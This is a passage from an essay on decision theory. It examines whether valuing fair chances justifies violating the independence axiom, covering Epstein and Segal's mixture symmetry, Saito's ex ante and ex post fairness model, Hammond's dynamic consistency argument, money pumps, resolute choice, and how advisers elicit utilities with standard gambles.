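V is a quadratic function, because it multiplies the two chances together. Epstein and Segal derived functions of this kind from axioms, in response to Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. Like Harsanyi, they assume that each individual maximises expected utility. They also assume that social preferences are continuous, and that society prefers one lottery to another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. But they replace independence for society with two conditions:

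- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between the mixture pA + (1−p)B and its mirror image (1−p)A + pB.
- Randomisation preference: if society is indifferent between A and B, but one person prefers A and another prefers B, then an even mixture of the two is better than either.

Mixture symmetry follows from independence, which makes both mixtures as good as A, but it is much weaker. For the parent, it requires only that a coin favouring the son by two to one be as good as a coin favouring the daughter by two to one. If she preferred one of these coins, she would show a bias that contradicts her claim to be indifferent between the children.

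Epstein and Segal prove that a society satisfies their conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by a function

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼUᵢUⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢUᵢ,

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility and the a's and b's are constants. W must rise with each person's expected utility, and the midpoint between two equally good distributions of expected utility must be better than both. If having the car has a utility of 1 for each child and not having it has a utility of 0, the children's expected utilities are their chances, s and d. V is then one of these functions, with both b's equal to 10, and 0.2 for each of the two a's that link the children.

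Quadratic functions satisfy the conditions because of the shape of their graphs. As the mixture changes from all A to all B, a quadratic function traces a parabola or a straight line. A parabola with the same height at both ends is symmetrical about the middle, so mirror-image mixtures have the same value. If it curves downwards, the even mixture is best.

It is harder to prove that only quadratic functions work. For this, Epstein and Segal rely on *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991), which introduced mixture symmetry for choices under risk. Other theorists had already weakened independence to betweenness, the condition that a mixture of two lotteries is never better or worse than both. Disappointment aversion theory keeps betweenness, so it can't represent the parent's preferences. Mixture symmetry is weaker than betweenness and allows them.

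Mixture symmetry does rule out some other formulas for fairness. One such formula adds the square roots of the two children's chances of getting the car. Under this formula, a sure gift to the son is worth 1, and so is a lottery that gives each child a 25% chance and leaves a 50% chance that nobody gets the car. A mixture of one third gift and two thirds lottery is worth about 1.12, but a mixture of two thirds gift and one third lottery is worth about 1.15. The formula violates mixture symmetry because the two mixtures should be worth the same.

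Epstein and Segal think that if society is indifferent between two lotteries, that alone is a compelling reason for it to be indifferent between mirror-image mixtures of them, because it has judged that the competing claims balance. This is convincing when the lotteries differ only in which child they favour, but less so here, because one lottery also wastes the car half the time.

Epstein and Segal don't extend the principle to three lotteries. Suppose that whenever A, B and C were equally good, we could swap the probabilities of A and B in any mixture of the three without making it better or worse. If C were the same lottery as B, every mixture of A and B would be equally good, so a fair toss between them would be no better than either one. They reply that adding C destroys the symmetry between A and B.

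Mixture symmetry has little appeal for Ann, the climber. It implies that if a climb with a 2% risk of death is exactly as good as a harmless one, then any two risks between 0% and 2% that are equally far from 1% are equally good. If a midpoint mixture is also better than the ends, her best risk has to be exactly halfway between zero and the risk she finds as good as zero. With the utilities we gave her earlier, her best risk was 1%, but she found a harmless climb as good as one with a risk of about 8%. She has no reason to change these preferences, because she is choosing between climbs, not between people with competing claims. A non-linear theory can represent Ann, but it needs another justification for the shape of her curve.

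For a whole society, the simplest way to treat everyone alike is to rank lotteries by

μ² − K × variance,

where μ is the average of people's expected utilities, the variance measures how unequal they are, and K measures how much society minds the inequality. If K is zero, this gives the same ranking as utilitarianism. To use the formula, we must be able to say that one person is twice as well off as another. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that this needs a further assumption, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no natural zero.

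### Equal chances or equal results?

V depends only on the two chances, so it can't distinguish between lotteries in which the children win together and lotteries in which only one of them wins. Suppose the parent could afford two cars and had to choose between these coins:

- On heads both children get a car, and on tails neither does.
- On heads the son gets a car, and on tails the daughter does.

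Each child has an even chance with either coin, so V is 10.1 for both coins. Someone who cares about ex post fairness may prefer the first coin, because the children end up equal whichever way it lands.

Fudenberg and Levine show that this concern is hard to combine with the others. They consider a person who divides money between herself and a partner. Suppose she finds $8 for herself and $5 for the partner at least as good as $7 each. Then suppose a coin toss will give her $1,000 and the partner nothing on heads, and she must choose between the same two divisions for tails. She may strictly prefer $7 each on tails, because the partner does so badly on heads. This preference, which Fudenberg and Levine call ex ante fairness "for you", violates independence even when the axiom applies only to fair coins. So does preferring more for herself on tails because she would do badly on heads.

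Their second theorem is about ex post fairness. Suppose she prefers winning a prize when her partner wins one to winning it when the partner doesn't, and that she doesn't care which side of the coin is which. Fudenberg and Levine show that her preferences about her own prizes can't then be independent of how they are matched with the partner's:

1. The partner wins on heads. She prefers to win on heads too, so that they win together.
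2. Now move the partner's prize to tails. If her preferences about her own prizes ignore the matching, she still prefers to win on heads.
3. But winning on heads now means that they win separately. She therefore prefers winning separately to winning together, which contradicts the first step.

The two theorems create a dilemma for anyone who wants to extend a theory of fairness from outcomes that are certain to lotteries. Suppose someone cares about equality. If we take the expected value of her utility for each division of the money, she satisfies independence and can care about ex post fairness, but not ex ante fairness. If we instead apply the same utility function to each person's average payoff, she can care about ex ante fairness, but not ex post fairness. To care about both, she has to give up independence and let her attitude to her own risks depend on what happens to other people.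 Neither sacrifice seems irrational for her, but together they make her choices much harder to predict from those she makes for herself alone.

Fudenberg and Levine suggest combining the two calculations, and Saito derives this combination from axioms. He values a lottery at

δ × U(average payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (average of U),

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of equal chances relative to equal results. For U, he uses a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It starts with a person's own payoff, subtracts α times the amount by which someone else is ahead of him (envy), and subtracts β times the amount by which he is ahead of someone else (guilt).

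In Saito's example, a man finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to go secretly or toss a coin with his brother for it. Suppose α = 1, β = 0.6 and the ticket is worth 1. His utility is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if he keeps the ticket and −1 if his brother gets it. The table also includes an imaginary coin toss that decides whether both brothers go or neither does. Its last column uses δ = 0.9.

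| Option | U of the average payoffs | Average of U | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss for the ticket | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.42 |
| Toss to decide whether both go or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

He tosses for the ticket, but he would prefer that both brothers go or neither does. If δ were below 0.875, he would keep the ticket, because the toss leaves one brother with nothing and he minds losing more than he minds guilt.

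The parent has an easier choice than the brother. Whatever she does, one child will have a car and the other won't, so the inequality in results is the same either way. If we subtract a penalty k for that inequality and apply Saito's formula, picking a child is worth 10 − k and a fair toss is worth 10 − (1 − δ)k. She prefers the toss as long as equal chances have any weight (δ > 0).

Saito keeps part of independence. It holds when we mix two lotteries with the same equal division, because this mixing doesn't change who is ahead of whom. He also keeps a form of dominance. If one lottery is at least as good as another by the standards of both equal chances and equal results, it is at least as good overall.

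Feldman and López Vargas object that Saito's formula links concern for equal chances to tolerance of risk, though the two may be unrelated. Applying U to average payoffs ignores how widely the payoffs are spread, so a person with a higher δ cares more about equal chances and also tolerates more risk. They found no evidence for this link in their experiment. In their own model, people compare the whole range of each other's chances. Their measure therefore counts two children as unequal if one has £50 for certain and the other has an even chance of £100 or nothing. Saito's first term treats this as perfect equality because the average payoffs are the same. Their model also predicted choices involving risk better than a more flexible version of Saito's with the same number of parameters.

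An earlier model by Abhinash Borah measures equality of chances only by the other person's prospects. Saito objects that, under this measure, it makes no difference whether the chooser also has an even chance of the prize or is certain to get it. In the second case, the chances are unequal.

### Whose attitude to risk matters?

So far, only the parent has cared about fairness, while the children have just wanted the car. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) let the recipients have unusual attitudes to risk too, and ask when a planner should prefer a lottery. They assume that a prospect that is better for every person is better overall.

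Suppose a planner can give $100 to Ann or Bob, who are alike, either by tossing a coin or by picking one of them outright. Let c be the sure sum that Ann and Bob each find as good as an even chance of the $100, so that the toss is as good as giving each of them c. Let e be the sum for which the planner finds giving each of them e as good as giving $100 to one and nothing to the other. She then prefers the toss exactly when c is greater than e, that is, when she dislikes inequality more than Ann and Bob dislike risk.

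If Ann and Bob don't mind risk, c is $50, and the toss is better if the planner dislikes inequality at all. If they dislike risk and the planner is neutral about inequality, the toss is worse. Harsanyi's planner is always indifferent. For example, if everyone's utility is the square root of the money they get, an even chance of $100 is worth $25 to each person. The planner adds up utilities, so $25 each is as good as $100 for one of them, because 5 + 5 = 10.

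We can apply the same test to V, using chances in place of money. The parent finds a 49.5% chance of the car for each child about as good as giving it to one of them for certain. A coin toss gives each child a slightly higher chance, 50%, so she tosses the coin.

If people differ in their attitudes to risk, each has a different c. The planner prefers the toss if e is below the lowest c and opposes it if e is above the highest. If e is between the two, her preference depends on how she weighs one person's good against another's.

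This result creates a problem for rank-dependent utility even when we apply it only to the recipients. Suppose two patients need one kidney, and each weights a probability p by p². To each patient, a 50% chance of getting the kidney is then worth a quarter as much as getting it for certain, so a fair lottery provides only half as much total value as giving the kidney to one of them. A planner who wants to maximise total value should therefore avoid the lottery. A planner will prefer it only if she dislikes inequality enough to outweigh this loss.

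Buchak argues that when a planner doesn't know people's attitudes to risk, she should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that she would use that attitude both to estimate how good a chance is for each person and to judge inequality. So c and e would be equal, and she would have no reason to hold the lottery.

Some psychologists think people overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. A planner who adopted these weights might hold a lottery among three patients but accept a loss to avoid a lottery between two. Suppose a one-in-three chance is worth 0.36 of a kidney and a one-in-two chance is worth 0.45. The lottery among three is then worth 1.08 kidneys, but the lottery between two is worth only 0.9. It would be odd for fairness to depend on the number of patients in this way.

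Bradley and Stefánsson think their own theory does better, because if chances have diminishing marginal value, even a planner who only wants to maximise the total should hold the lottery. This argument doesn't require her to dislike inequality, only not to favour it. A planner who cares about equality has a separate reason to hold the lottery, since chances are among the goods she should distribute equally.

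The first argument depends on how good it really is for people to have chances, and the evidence from people's choices is mixed. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a chance may be good for someone whether or not she prefers having it. But this reply makes it harder to use people's choices as evidence for the theory.

They also accept that an unequal lottery may produce more good if people value chances differently. They say that if the marginal value of chances falls faster for Ann than for Bob, some lottery that favours Ann is better than an equal one. This isn't always true. Suppose a chance p is worth √p to Ann and p^0.8 to Bob. Equal chances have a total value of about 1.28. Giving Ann a two-thirds chance lowers the total to 1.23, but giving her a one-third chance raises it to 1.30, because Ann gets so much from a small chance that the rest is more valuable to Bob. With other curves, a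 lottery that favours Ann would be better, and with parabolas like the parent's, an equal lottery is best.

### Is the difference more than bookkeeping?

We can also write V as an average. Suppose the son's having the car is worth 10 + 0.2d, and the daughter's is worth 10 + 0.2s. The expected utility of a lottery is then

s(10 + 0.2d) + d(10 + 0.2s) = 10(s + d) + 0.4sd,

which is V. In a fair toss, each result is worth 10.1, just as it was when we redescribed the outcomes. This is the formula Σ p(x)u(x, p) again, and Bradley and Stefánsson use the same form for their own theory. So a parent who gives up independence can make exactly the same choices among these lotteries as a parent who puts the chances into her outcomes.

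As before, we can also remove the separate bonus for equality. If we add 250 to V and divide by 0.4, we get (s + 25)(d + 25). Taking the logarithm gives

ln(s + 25) + ln(d + 25),

which ranks the lotteries in the same order. Her ranking therefore can't tell us whether she cares about equality between the children or simply thinks that the first part of each child's chance matters most.

The two routes do have different axioms. Without independence, the parent can still satisfy conditions such as mixture symmetry, which apply to lotteries she could actually run. After redescription, she satisfies independence only because it has no possible mixtures to apply to. Epstein and Segal's conditions also exclude the prime-number parent, who is indifferent between the children but doesn't prefer a fair toss to picking one. Someone who redescribes outcomes could exclude her too by imposing the same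 conditions on the new utilities. On either route, though, the restriction comes from a judgement about fairness, which randomisation preference assumes and Harsanyi denied.

They also assign value to different things. After redescription, the son having the car is a better result if he won it in a fair toss. V gives a value only to the lottery and leaves open whether the result is any better. We might learn which description fits the parent from her reaction to her sister's phone call, but that reaction wouldn't change how she ranks the lotteries.

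Karni's approach and Epstein and Segal's can lead to different choices when a lottery has two stages. Karni treats each procedure for allocating the good as a single outcome. He keeps independence for lotteries that select a procedure, but lets the value of a procedure depend non-linearly on the chances it gives people. He also assumes that individuals themselves value fair procedures, whereas Epstein and Segal add the concern for fairness at the level of society.

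The two approaches therefore give different values for the earlier plan in which the first coin alone settles which child gets the car. Karni counts the chances after the first stage and so values the plan at 10, while Epstein and Segal count the chances at the start and value it at 10.1.

To support his answer, Karni imagines people choosing a procedure behind a "veil of amnesia", knowing that they will later forget how they chose it. Once they had forgotten, they would see a procedure that favours one of them as arbitrary, so they have a reason to choose a fair one from the start. But the parent's children can remember the first coin, and if they do, they have little reason to think the plan treated them unfairly.

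## Do such preferences lead to inconsistent choices over time?

In Karni's version of Machina's example, the mother would rather toss a coin for her one ticket to Disney World than simply give it to either child. Suppose the coin lands heads and Abigail wins. Benjamin can argue that his mother should toss again, because she still has one ticket and two children, and she has just said that a toss is better than giving the ticket to Abigail. With the numbers from the car example, giving the ticket to Abigail is worth 10 and a new toss is worth 10.1. The same will be true after every toss, so a mother who accepts this argument will never hand over the ticket.

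An expected utility maximiser doesn't have this problem, because she never prefers a toss to the better of its two results. Decision theorists have turned this contrast into a general argument that people who violate independence will fail to carry out their own plans.

### Three premises

Peter Hammond published the best-known version of the argument in 1988. Bradley and Stefánsson set it out with three premises:

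- Consequentialism: what a person chooses at any point depends only on what can still happen. (The moral theory of the same name is a different thing.)
- Reduction: she ranks plans in the same way as the one-shot options they amount to. For example, a plan to take £61 if a coin lands heads ranks with a ticket that has an even chance of £61.
- Dynamic consistency: at each later choice, she carries out the plan she chose at the start.

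Suppose someone prefers f to g if it rains and if it stays dry, but prefers g to f when she doesn't know what the weather will be. She must choose after seeing the weather. By Reduction, she plans to choose g whatever the weather, but by Consequentialism she will choose f, so she is certain to break her plan. Thoma explains in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that, given some technical assumptions, anyone who satisfies all of Hammond's requirements must be an expected utility maximiser.

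Machina rejects Consequentialism. On his view, a risk that someone has borne has been consumed, but it can still matter to what she should do next. The mother can therefore tell Benjamin that he has had his chance.

People who violate independence can deal with a change in their preferences in three ways. A myopic chooser does whatever looks best at each moment and ignores what she will want later. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices, treats them as fixed, and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even when she would choose differently if starting afresh. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication.

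### A coin toss with a small cost

When the two children are equally good recipients, the mother loses nothing by following the result of the coin toss. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore consider a case with a third possible recipient, R. Someone can either give a good to R or toss a coin to decide whether B or G gets it. If she tosses the coin, the winner has to bear a small burden.

Suppose the good is worth 10 whoever gets it, the cost is 0.05, and an even chance for two people adds 0.1, as it did for the parent. Giving the good to R is worth 10, and the toss is worth 9.95 + 0.1 = 10.05, so she prefers the toss. But once the coin has landed, giving the good to the winner is worth 9.95 and giving it to R is worth 10, so if she considers only the outcomes still possible, she gives it to R.

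| Type of chooser | Before the toss | After the toss | Premise she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Tosses the coin | Gives the good to R | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Gives the good to R | (no toss) | Reduction |
| Resolute | Tosses the coin | Gives the good to the winner | Consequentialism |

The myopic chooser could say that her change of mind is reasonable, because B and G had equal chances before the toss and no longer do. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that she should have foreseen this. The sophisticated chooser does, and concludes that she can't use a coin to be fair if doing so costs anything. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people often settle things by tossing a coin and usually stick to the result.

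Bradley and Stefánsson themselves answer that the toss benefits B and G before it lands, by giving each of them a chance. If chances have value in themselves, part of this benefit remains however the coin lands. Giving the good to R afterwards would destroy that part. A sophisticated chooser can therefore predict that she will follow the coin, because that will still be the best thing to do. They compare this to what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice, which combines sophistication and resoluteness.

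This answer works only if she can still destroy the benefit of the chances after the coin toss. Suppose B has won. Giving B the good is worth 9.95 plus 0.1 for the chances, or 10.05. If giving the good to R cancels the 0.1, that option is worth 10 and she follows the coin. But if B and G have already had the benefit of their chances, giving the good to R is worth 10.1 and she should do that instead.

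A past chance seems impossible to undo. If she sincerely meant to follow the coin and later changed her mind, B and G each had a chance while it was in the air. The answer is more convincing about a habit than about a single lapse, because someone who always gives the good to R after tossing never gives B or G a chance, however many coins she tosses. Bradley and Stefánsson could say that a chance benefits B only if she follows the result, but then some of the value comes from keeping a commitment to B.

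The question of how to describe the outcomes remains open. If an outcome includes only who gets the good, someone who follows the coin violates Consequentialism, because she is taking a past chance into account. If it also includes the chances, she formally satisfies Consequentialism, but we then have to redescribe the one-shot choice in the same way, which brings back the problems of redescription.

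### Why not toss again?

Bradley and Stefánsson give a second reply to Benjamin. If his mother tosses again when Abigail wins the first toss, but stops when he wins it, his overall chance is ½ + ¼ = ¾ and Abigail's is ¼. By the parent's formula, that plan is worth 10.075, less than the 10.1 from stopping after one toss.

This explains why she shouldn't toss again just because Benjamin complained. She could still decide in advance to toss twice and count only the second result, which gives each child an even chance. That plan is also worth 10.1, so a mother who counts the chances from the start gains nothing from the extra toss.

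In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, the people who switched from equal totals to equal splits did something like tossing again. Suppose household A holds all ten red tickets in a draw, and these people give household B all ten blue ones. If they split the blue tickets equally after learning that the winning ticket is blue, A's overall chance of winning rises to 75%, the same as Benjamin's.

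When participants could commit to their choices in advance, about 40% strictly preferred to do so and about 30% preferred to stay flexible. But those who tended to switch were especially likely to prefer flexibility, and Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many who committed only wanted to avoid entering their choices twice. This is part of their evidence that many people were following a simple rule and did not see the second split as a lapse.

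Ittay Nissan-Rozen gives a different answer, that once the coin has landed heads, Abigail owns the ticket and Benjamin no longer has a claim to it. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this answer and consider it compatible with theirs. It also explains why R has no claim after a toss between B and G. And if the mother announced that one toss would settle the matter, it rules out a second toss even if she originally considered tossing twice.

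It is less clear why a coin toss should transfer ownership. If the mother promised the ticket to the winner, the promise may be enough. But if she tossed the coin alone and told nobody, it would be odd to say that Abigail already owned a ticket she had never heard of. The ownership answer also bases the mother's reason for stopping on property and promises, so it doesn't show that past chances matter in themselves.

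A concern for equal chances can also make someone avoid free information. If the mother sees how the coin has landed before saying which child gets the ticket on heads, she can no longer use the toss to give them equal chances. She might pay a little to keep the coin covered until she has decided, though she wouldn't mind learning the result afterwards. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this consequence.

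### Paying twice for nothing

A stranger could profit from a myopic chooser in the case of R, B and G. Suppose she plans to give the good to R. For a fee that costs her 0.01, the stranger offers to toss a coin between B and G instead. The toss is worth 0.05 more to her than her plan, so she pays. Whichever of them wins, she then prefers to give the good to R, by 10 to 9.95, and pays the stranger another 0.01 to cancel the result. R gets the good, as she first planned, but she has lost 0.02 however the coin landed.

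This is a money pump like the one against cyclic preferences, except that it depends on her preferences changing over time. She has a reason to regret it even if she values chances for their own sake. She paid the first fee to give B and G a chance, but they never had one because she was always going to cancel the result.

A sophisticated chooser refuses the first offer because she knows she would accept the second. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, originally claimed that this made her immune to money pumps. In a comment, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that a money pump, as usually defined, only requires her to pay for something she could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices she would face.

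She may do that by paying to bind herself. Suppose a lawyer can force her to follow the coin for a fee of 0.02. She hires the lawyer because the toss is worth 10.03 with the contract, and without it she expects to give the good to R, which is worth 10. But she could have tossed the same coin and given the good to the same winner without paying the fee. Thornley's correction led to a note in the essay saying that sophisticated choosers really are exploitable. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* treats this sure loss as a more promising argument for independence than the fact that a chooser abandons her own plan.

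A resolute chooser tosses the coin, follows the result, and refuses to pay anyone to cancel it, so she doesn't need the lawyer. The essay uses her to defend violations of independence. It argues that Hammond derived independence from two requirements, dynamic consistency and Consequentialism, but that dynamic consistency alone is enough to prevent the money pump. A person can therefore give up Consequentialism and violate independence without losing money to the pump.

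### Is it rational to be resolute?

Thornley objects that resolute choice is itself hard to defend, and summarises a dilemma from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. When the coin has landed and the resolute chooser has to give B the good, she either prefers to give it to R or doesn't. If she does, she acts against her own preference, which seems a poor way to get what she wants. If she doesn't, she has changed her preferences to fit the plan, so her conduct does not justify the preferences she started with.

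The essay's author replies that her preference was always about the whole course of events and never changed. Similarly, the parent can say that she wanted the children to have equal chances and the car to go to the winner, and that she still wants both after the toss. Gustafsson's dilemma is stronger against someone who thinks, once the coin has landed, that giving the good to R would be better in every way that matters to her. If she follows the coin anyway, she needs a reason, and having planned to is a weak one when only the winner would be worse off for the change.

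Thoma thinks settling the dispute depends on whether a person cares about lotteries for their own sake or only as a means to good outcomes. If the person cares about lotteries for their own sake, the options after the toss differ from those before it, and we can't show that choosing differently is irrational. A sure loss is a real failure for someone who cares only about outcomes, but they can avoid it by sticking to their plan, without obeying independence. The argument therefore doesn't prove in either case that rationality requires independence.

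The parent belongs in the first group, because she values equal chances for their own sake. Thoma warns that if attitudes to lotteries are among a person's basic ends, we can't defend even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty as ways of achieving those ends. Stochastic dominance is one such principle, and we saw Ann, the climber, violate it.

Another commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* doubted its main example, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. People who obey independence also stick to their plans, so the fact that she sticks to hers proves nothing. The commenter asked for a case where a fresh evaluation would favour departing from the plan but the person is right to follow it anyway. The investor may not be such a case, and some commenters doubted that she violates independence at all. R, B and G provide a conflict between the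 plan and a fresh evaluation, although whether following the plan is right in that case is still disputed.

### The couple and the job offer

Scott Garrabrant, whom the essay quotes, thinks the mistake in expected utility theory comes earlier. In his view, every argument for the theory assumes that once you have observed something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which it went differently. He uses the example of a married couple to show what it would mean to keep caring about those worlds.

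Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. He would like California much more than Boston, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston, so they will certainly move there if the offer comes. Because Bob does so well if he gets the offer, they decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't.

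Garrabrant gives no numbers, but the ones below fit his story. The couple multiply their expected utilities, which favours options that are good for both of them. (The parent's formula can also be written as a product of this kind.)

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
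| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta as the fallback to an 80% chance of California. This violates independence, which requires their preference between the two cities to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of California.

Suppose the job offer doesn't come, and the couple can switch to Boston for a penny. A couple who looked only at the options still open would pay. Garrabrant's couple refuse, because they still count what Bob would have gained in California. Their attitude is easiest to understand as a bargain in which Alice agreed to give up Atlanta if Bob got the job, and Bob agreed to give up Boston if he didn't. Bob is like someone who buys fire insurance and doesn't ask for the premium back when the house hasn't burned down.

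But Garrabrant goes further. Suppose they accept the job without discussing Atlanta or Boston, and the offer then falls through overnight. He thinks they might still choose Atlanta, because they would have agreed to that if they had considered the possibility. Bob could fairly object that he has lost the job he wanted and must now also give up his favourite city because of an agreement he never made. And if hypothetical agreements count, Alice or Bob could bring up any opportunity either of them has ever missed.

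### When the thrill is over

Ann has to take past danger into account for much the same reason as the mother. We gave her utilities of 10 for a safe summit, 100 for a summit reached at a risk of death of at least 1%, and −1,000 for death. Suppose she has survived a dangerous rock face and has only a safe walk left. If she ignores the danger she has already faced, the walk has a utility of 10, while a detour across another face with a 1% risk of death has an expected utility of 89, so she takes the detour. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, and her chance of dying within 69 detours is about 50%.

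If Ann counts the danger she has already faced, the walk is worth 100 and the detour is still worth 89, so she walks to the top. This is surely closer to what climbers want. Ann values having shown courage, and she has shown it by the time she reaches the path.

Someone who wants the excitement of a gamble is different, because the excitement ends when the coin lands. She can then want to bet again without being inconsistent. Her problem comes from Reduction. Take the person whose thrill grows with the stakes, and who values an even chance of £100 at £62.50. A first coin toss determines whether she gets nothing or a choice between a sure £61 and a second toss for £100.

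- If she counts the two coins as a single lottery, a plan to take the £61 is worth about £38 and a plan to toss again is worth about £34. She plans to take the money. But if the first coin lands heads, she prefers the toss, by £62.50 to £61.
- If she counts each coin as a separate thrill, the second toss is worth £62.50 when she gets to it. An even chance of something worth £62.50 is worth about £39 to her now, so she plans to toss again and does so.

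Counting the thrills separately makes her consistent, and she doesn't have to remember any past chances. But it also makes her care about the number of stages in a lottery. A one-in-four chance of £100 is worth about £34 to her in a single draw and £39 when it depends on two coin tosses. If the same chance were split into a long series of very small risks, its value would approach £50. A casino could charge her more for a slower game, though she might think the extra excitement was worth the price.

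Bradley and Stefánsson also recommend giving up Reduction for the Allais choices. Suppose the person chooses only after learning that the draw has not produced the prize the two options share. In both pairs, she then chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of $5 million. If she wants to avoid risk or regret, she can take the sure million each time and plan to do so from the start, even though she would choose the gamble in the one-shot version of the second pair. She cares about when she finds things out, so she may pay to settle some of the uncertainty before choosing.

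### Remembering past chances

The mother and Ann can't use this solution, because what they care about is in the past by the time they make the later choice, so they need to know what happened. A parent who tossed a coin for the car and saw her son win should give it to him, while a parent with the same car and equally deserving children who hasn't yet tossed should still do so.

Forgetting doesn't always matter. If the parent remembers tossing the coin but not how it landed, she can toss again, and each child will still have had an even chance as long as she was equally likely to forget either result. If she remembers that the car was to go to her son, but not whether she chose him or he won the toss, a new toss is fair on the same condition. On Nissan-Rozen's view, however, a new toss may take the car away from a child who already owns it.

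## What practical guidance is lost?

A parent who cares about chances has to remember how they were distributed, and she is also harder to advise than a parent who cares only about who gets the car. Suppose this second parent slightly prefers that her son get it, and thinks the worst result is that neither child does. An adviser who uses expected utility theory can find her utilities the way we found the banana's. The adviser sets the utility of the son's getting the car at 1 and of neither child's getting it at 0, and then only has to ask for the probability p at which a gamble that gives the car to the son with probability p, and otherwise to nobody, is exactly as good as the daughter's getting it for certain.

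If she answers 95%, that answer alone determines the value of every lottery among the three outcomes. A lottery is worth s + 0.95d, where s and d are the son's and the daughter's chances of getting the car. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance for the son, a 30% chance for the daughter and a 10% chance of no car is worth 0.885. She should therefore prefer giving the car to her daughter for certain, which is worth 0.95.

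Decision analysts call the adviser's question a standard gamble. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes the same procedure for any number of outcomes. The procedure takes n − 2 answers for n outcomes.

*Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012) describes it as practically impossible for people to name an exact probability with confidence, and recommends yes-or-no questions instead. The adviser could ask whether the parent would accept a gamble with a 50% chance, then one with 75% or 25% depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers locate p to within one percentage point.

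There can also be too many outcomes to assess individually. A car with ten optional features comes in 1,024 versions, which would take 1,022 standard gambles. If each feature adds a fixed amount of utility regardless of the others, nine gambles are enough, because the adviser only has to find how a total utility of 1 is divided among the ten features. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) uses similar assumptions so that people can answer questions about one feature at a time. So even when expected utility theory applies, advisers often rely on further assumptions about the form of the utility function.

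### When the value may depend on the lottery in any way

The parent's answer of 95% is much less useful if the utility of an outcome can vary freely from one lottery to another. The adviser then learns from it only how the parent ranks one particular gamble against her daughter's having the car.

There are 5,151 lotteries over the three outcomes with whole-number percentages. Once we have fixed the two ends of the scale, we need only one more answer to value every lottery under expected utility theory. Under the unrestricted theory, we need a separate answer for each of the remaining 5,149. Since that theory can fit any ranking, as the example of the prime-number parent showed, we can use it to record her judgments but not to extend them to a new lottery.

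Even her views on a 60-40 coin and an 80-20 coin don't help the adviser with a 70-30 coin, unless he or she assumes that the value changes smoothly with the odds. That assumption probably holds for most parents. But it restricts how utility can depend on the chances, and the adviser can't give advice without some restriction of this kind.

### One further question

Suppose the parent is indifferent between the children, and the adviser assumes that she ranks lotteries by

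V = 10(s + d) + k·sd,

which is the earlier formula with an unknown number k in place of 0.4. To find k, the adviser asks for the largest risk of no car that she would accept in order to toss a fair coin instead of picking a child. If her answer is x, each child's chance is (1 − x)/2, and the toss is then exactly as good as picking:

10(1 − x) + k(1 − x)²/4 = 10.

Solving for k gives

k = 40x/(1 − x)².

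| Largest risk she accepts | k | Value of a fair toss with no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 10.01 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 10.10 |
| 5% | 2.22 | 10.55 |

A parent who accepts at most 1% therefore has a k of about 0.41, and the adviser can now answer questions the parent hasn't considered. For example, she might have to choose between a fair coin with a 0.5% risk of no car and a biased coin with no risk. The fair coin is worth about 10.05, so she should prefer a 70-30 coin, which is worth about 10.09, but not a 90-10 coin, which is worth 10.04.

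If she slightly prefers her son to have the car, she also has to answer the standard gamble question about her daughter. That question still works because the daughter has no chance in the gamble, so the fairness term is zero. Because she cares about fairness, she has to answer two questions instead of one.

Medical researchers use simple formulas in much the same way. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out a utility function for cancer trials that look for the best dose of a drug. Doctors can state one of its parameters, the efficacy of the current standard treatment, without considering gambles. The other parameters come from a few simple lotteries, and one further judgment sets the limit beyond which a treatment is unacceptable.

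Asking the minimum number of questions leaves no way to detect a mistake. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) notes that a chain of standard gambles gives just enough answers to fix the utilities, with none left over to measure error. Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, treats consistency checks as essential. The parent's adviser could ask her what risk she would accept for a 75-25 coin. With a k of 0.41, the answer should be about 0.75%. If she says 0.1%, the formula or one of her answers is wrong.

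Her answers may also be too rough to help much. If she isn't sure whether her limit is 0.5% or 2%, k could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.83. The adviser can still tell her to prefer a fair toss to a biased one when neither carries any risk, but can't say how much risk the fairness is worth.

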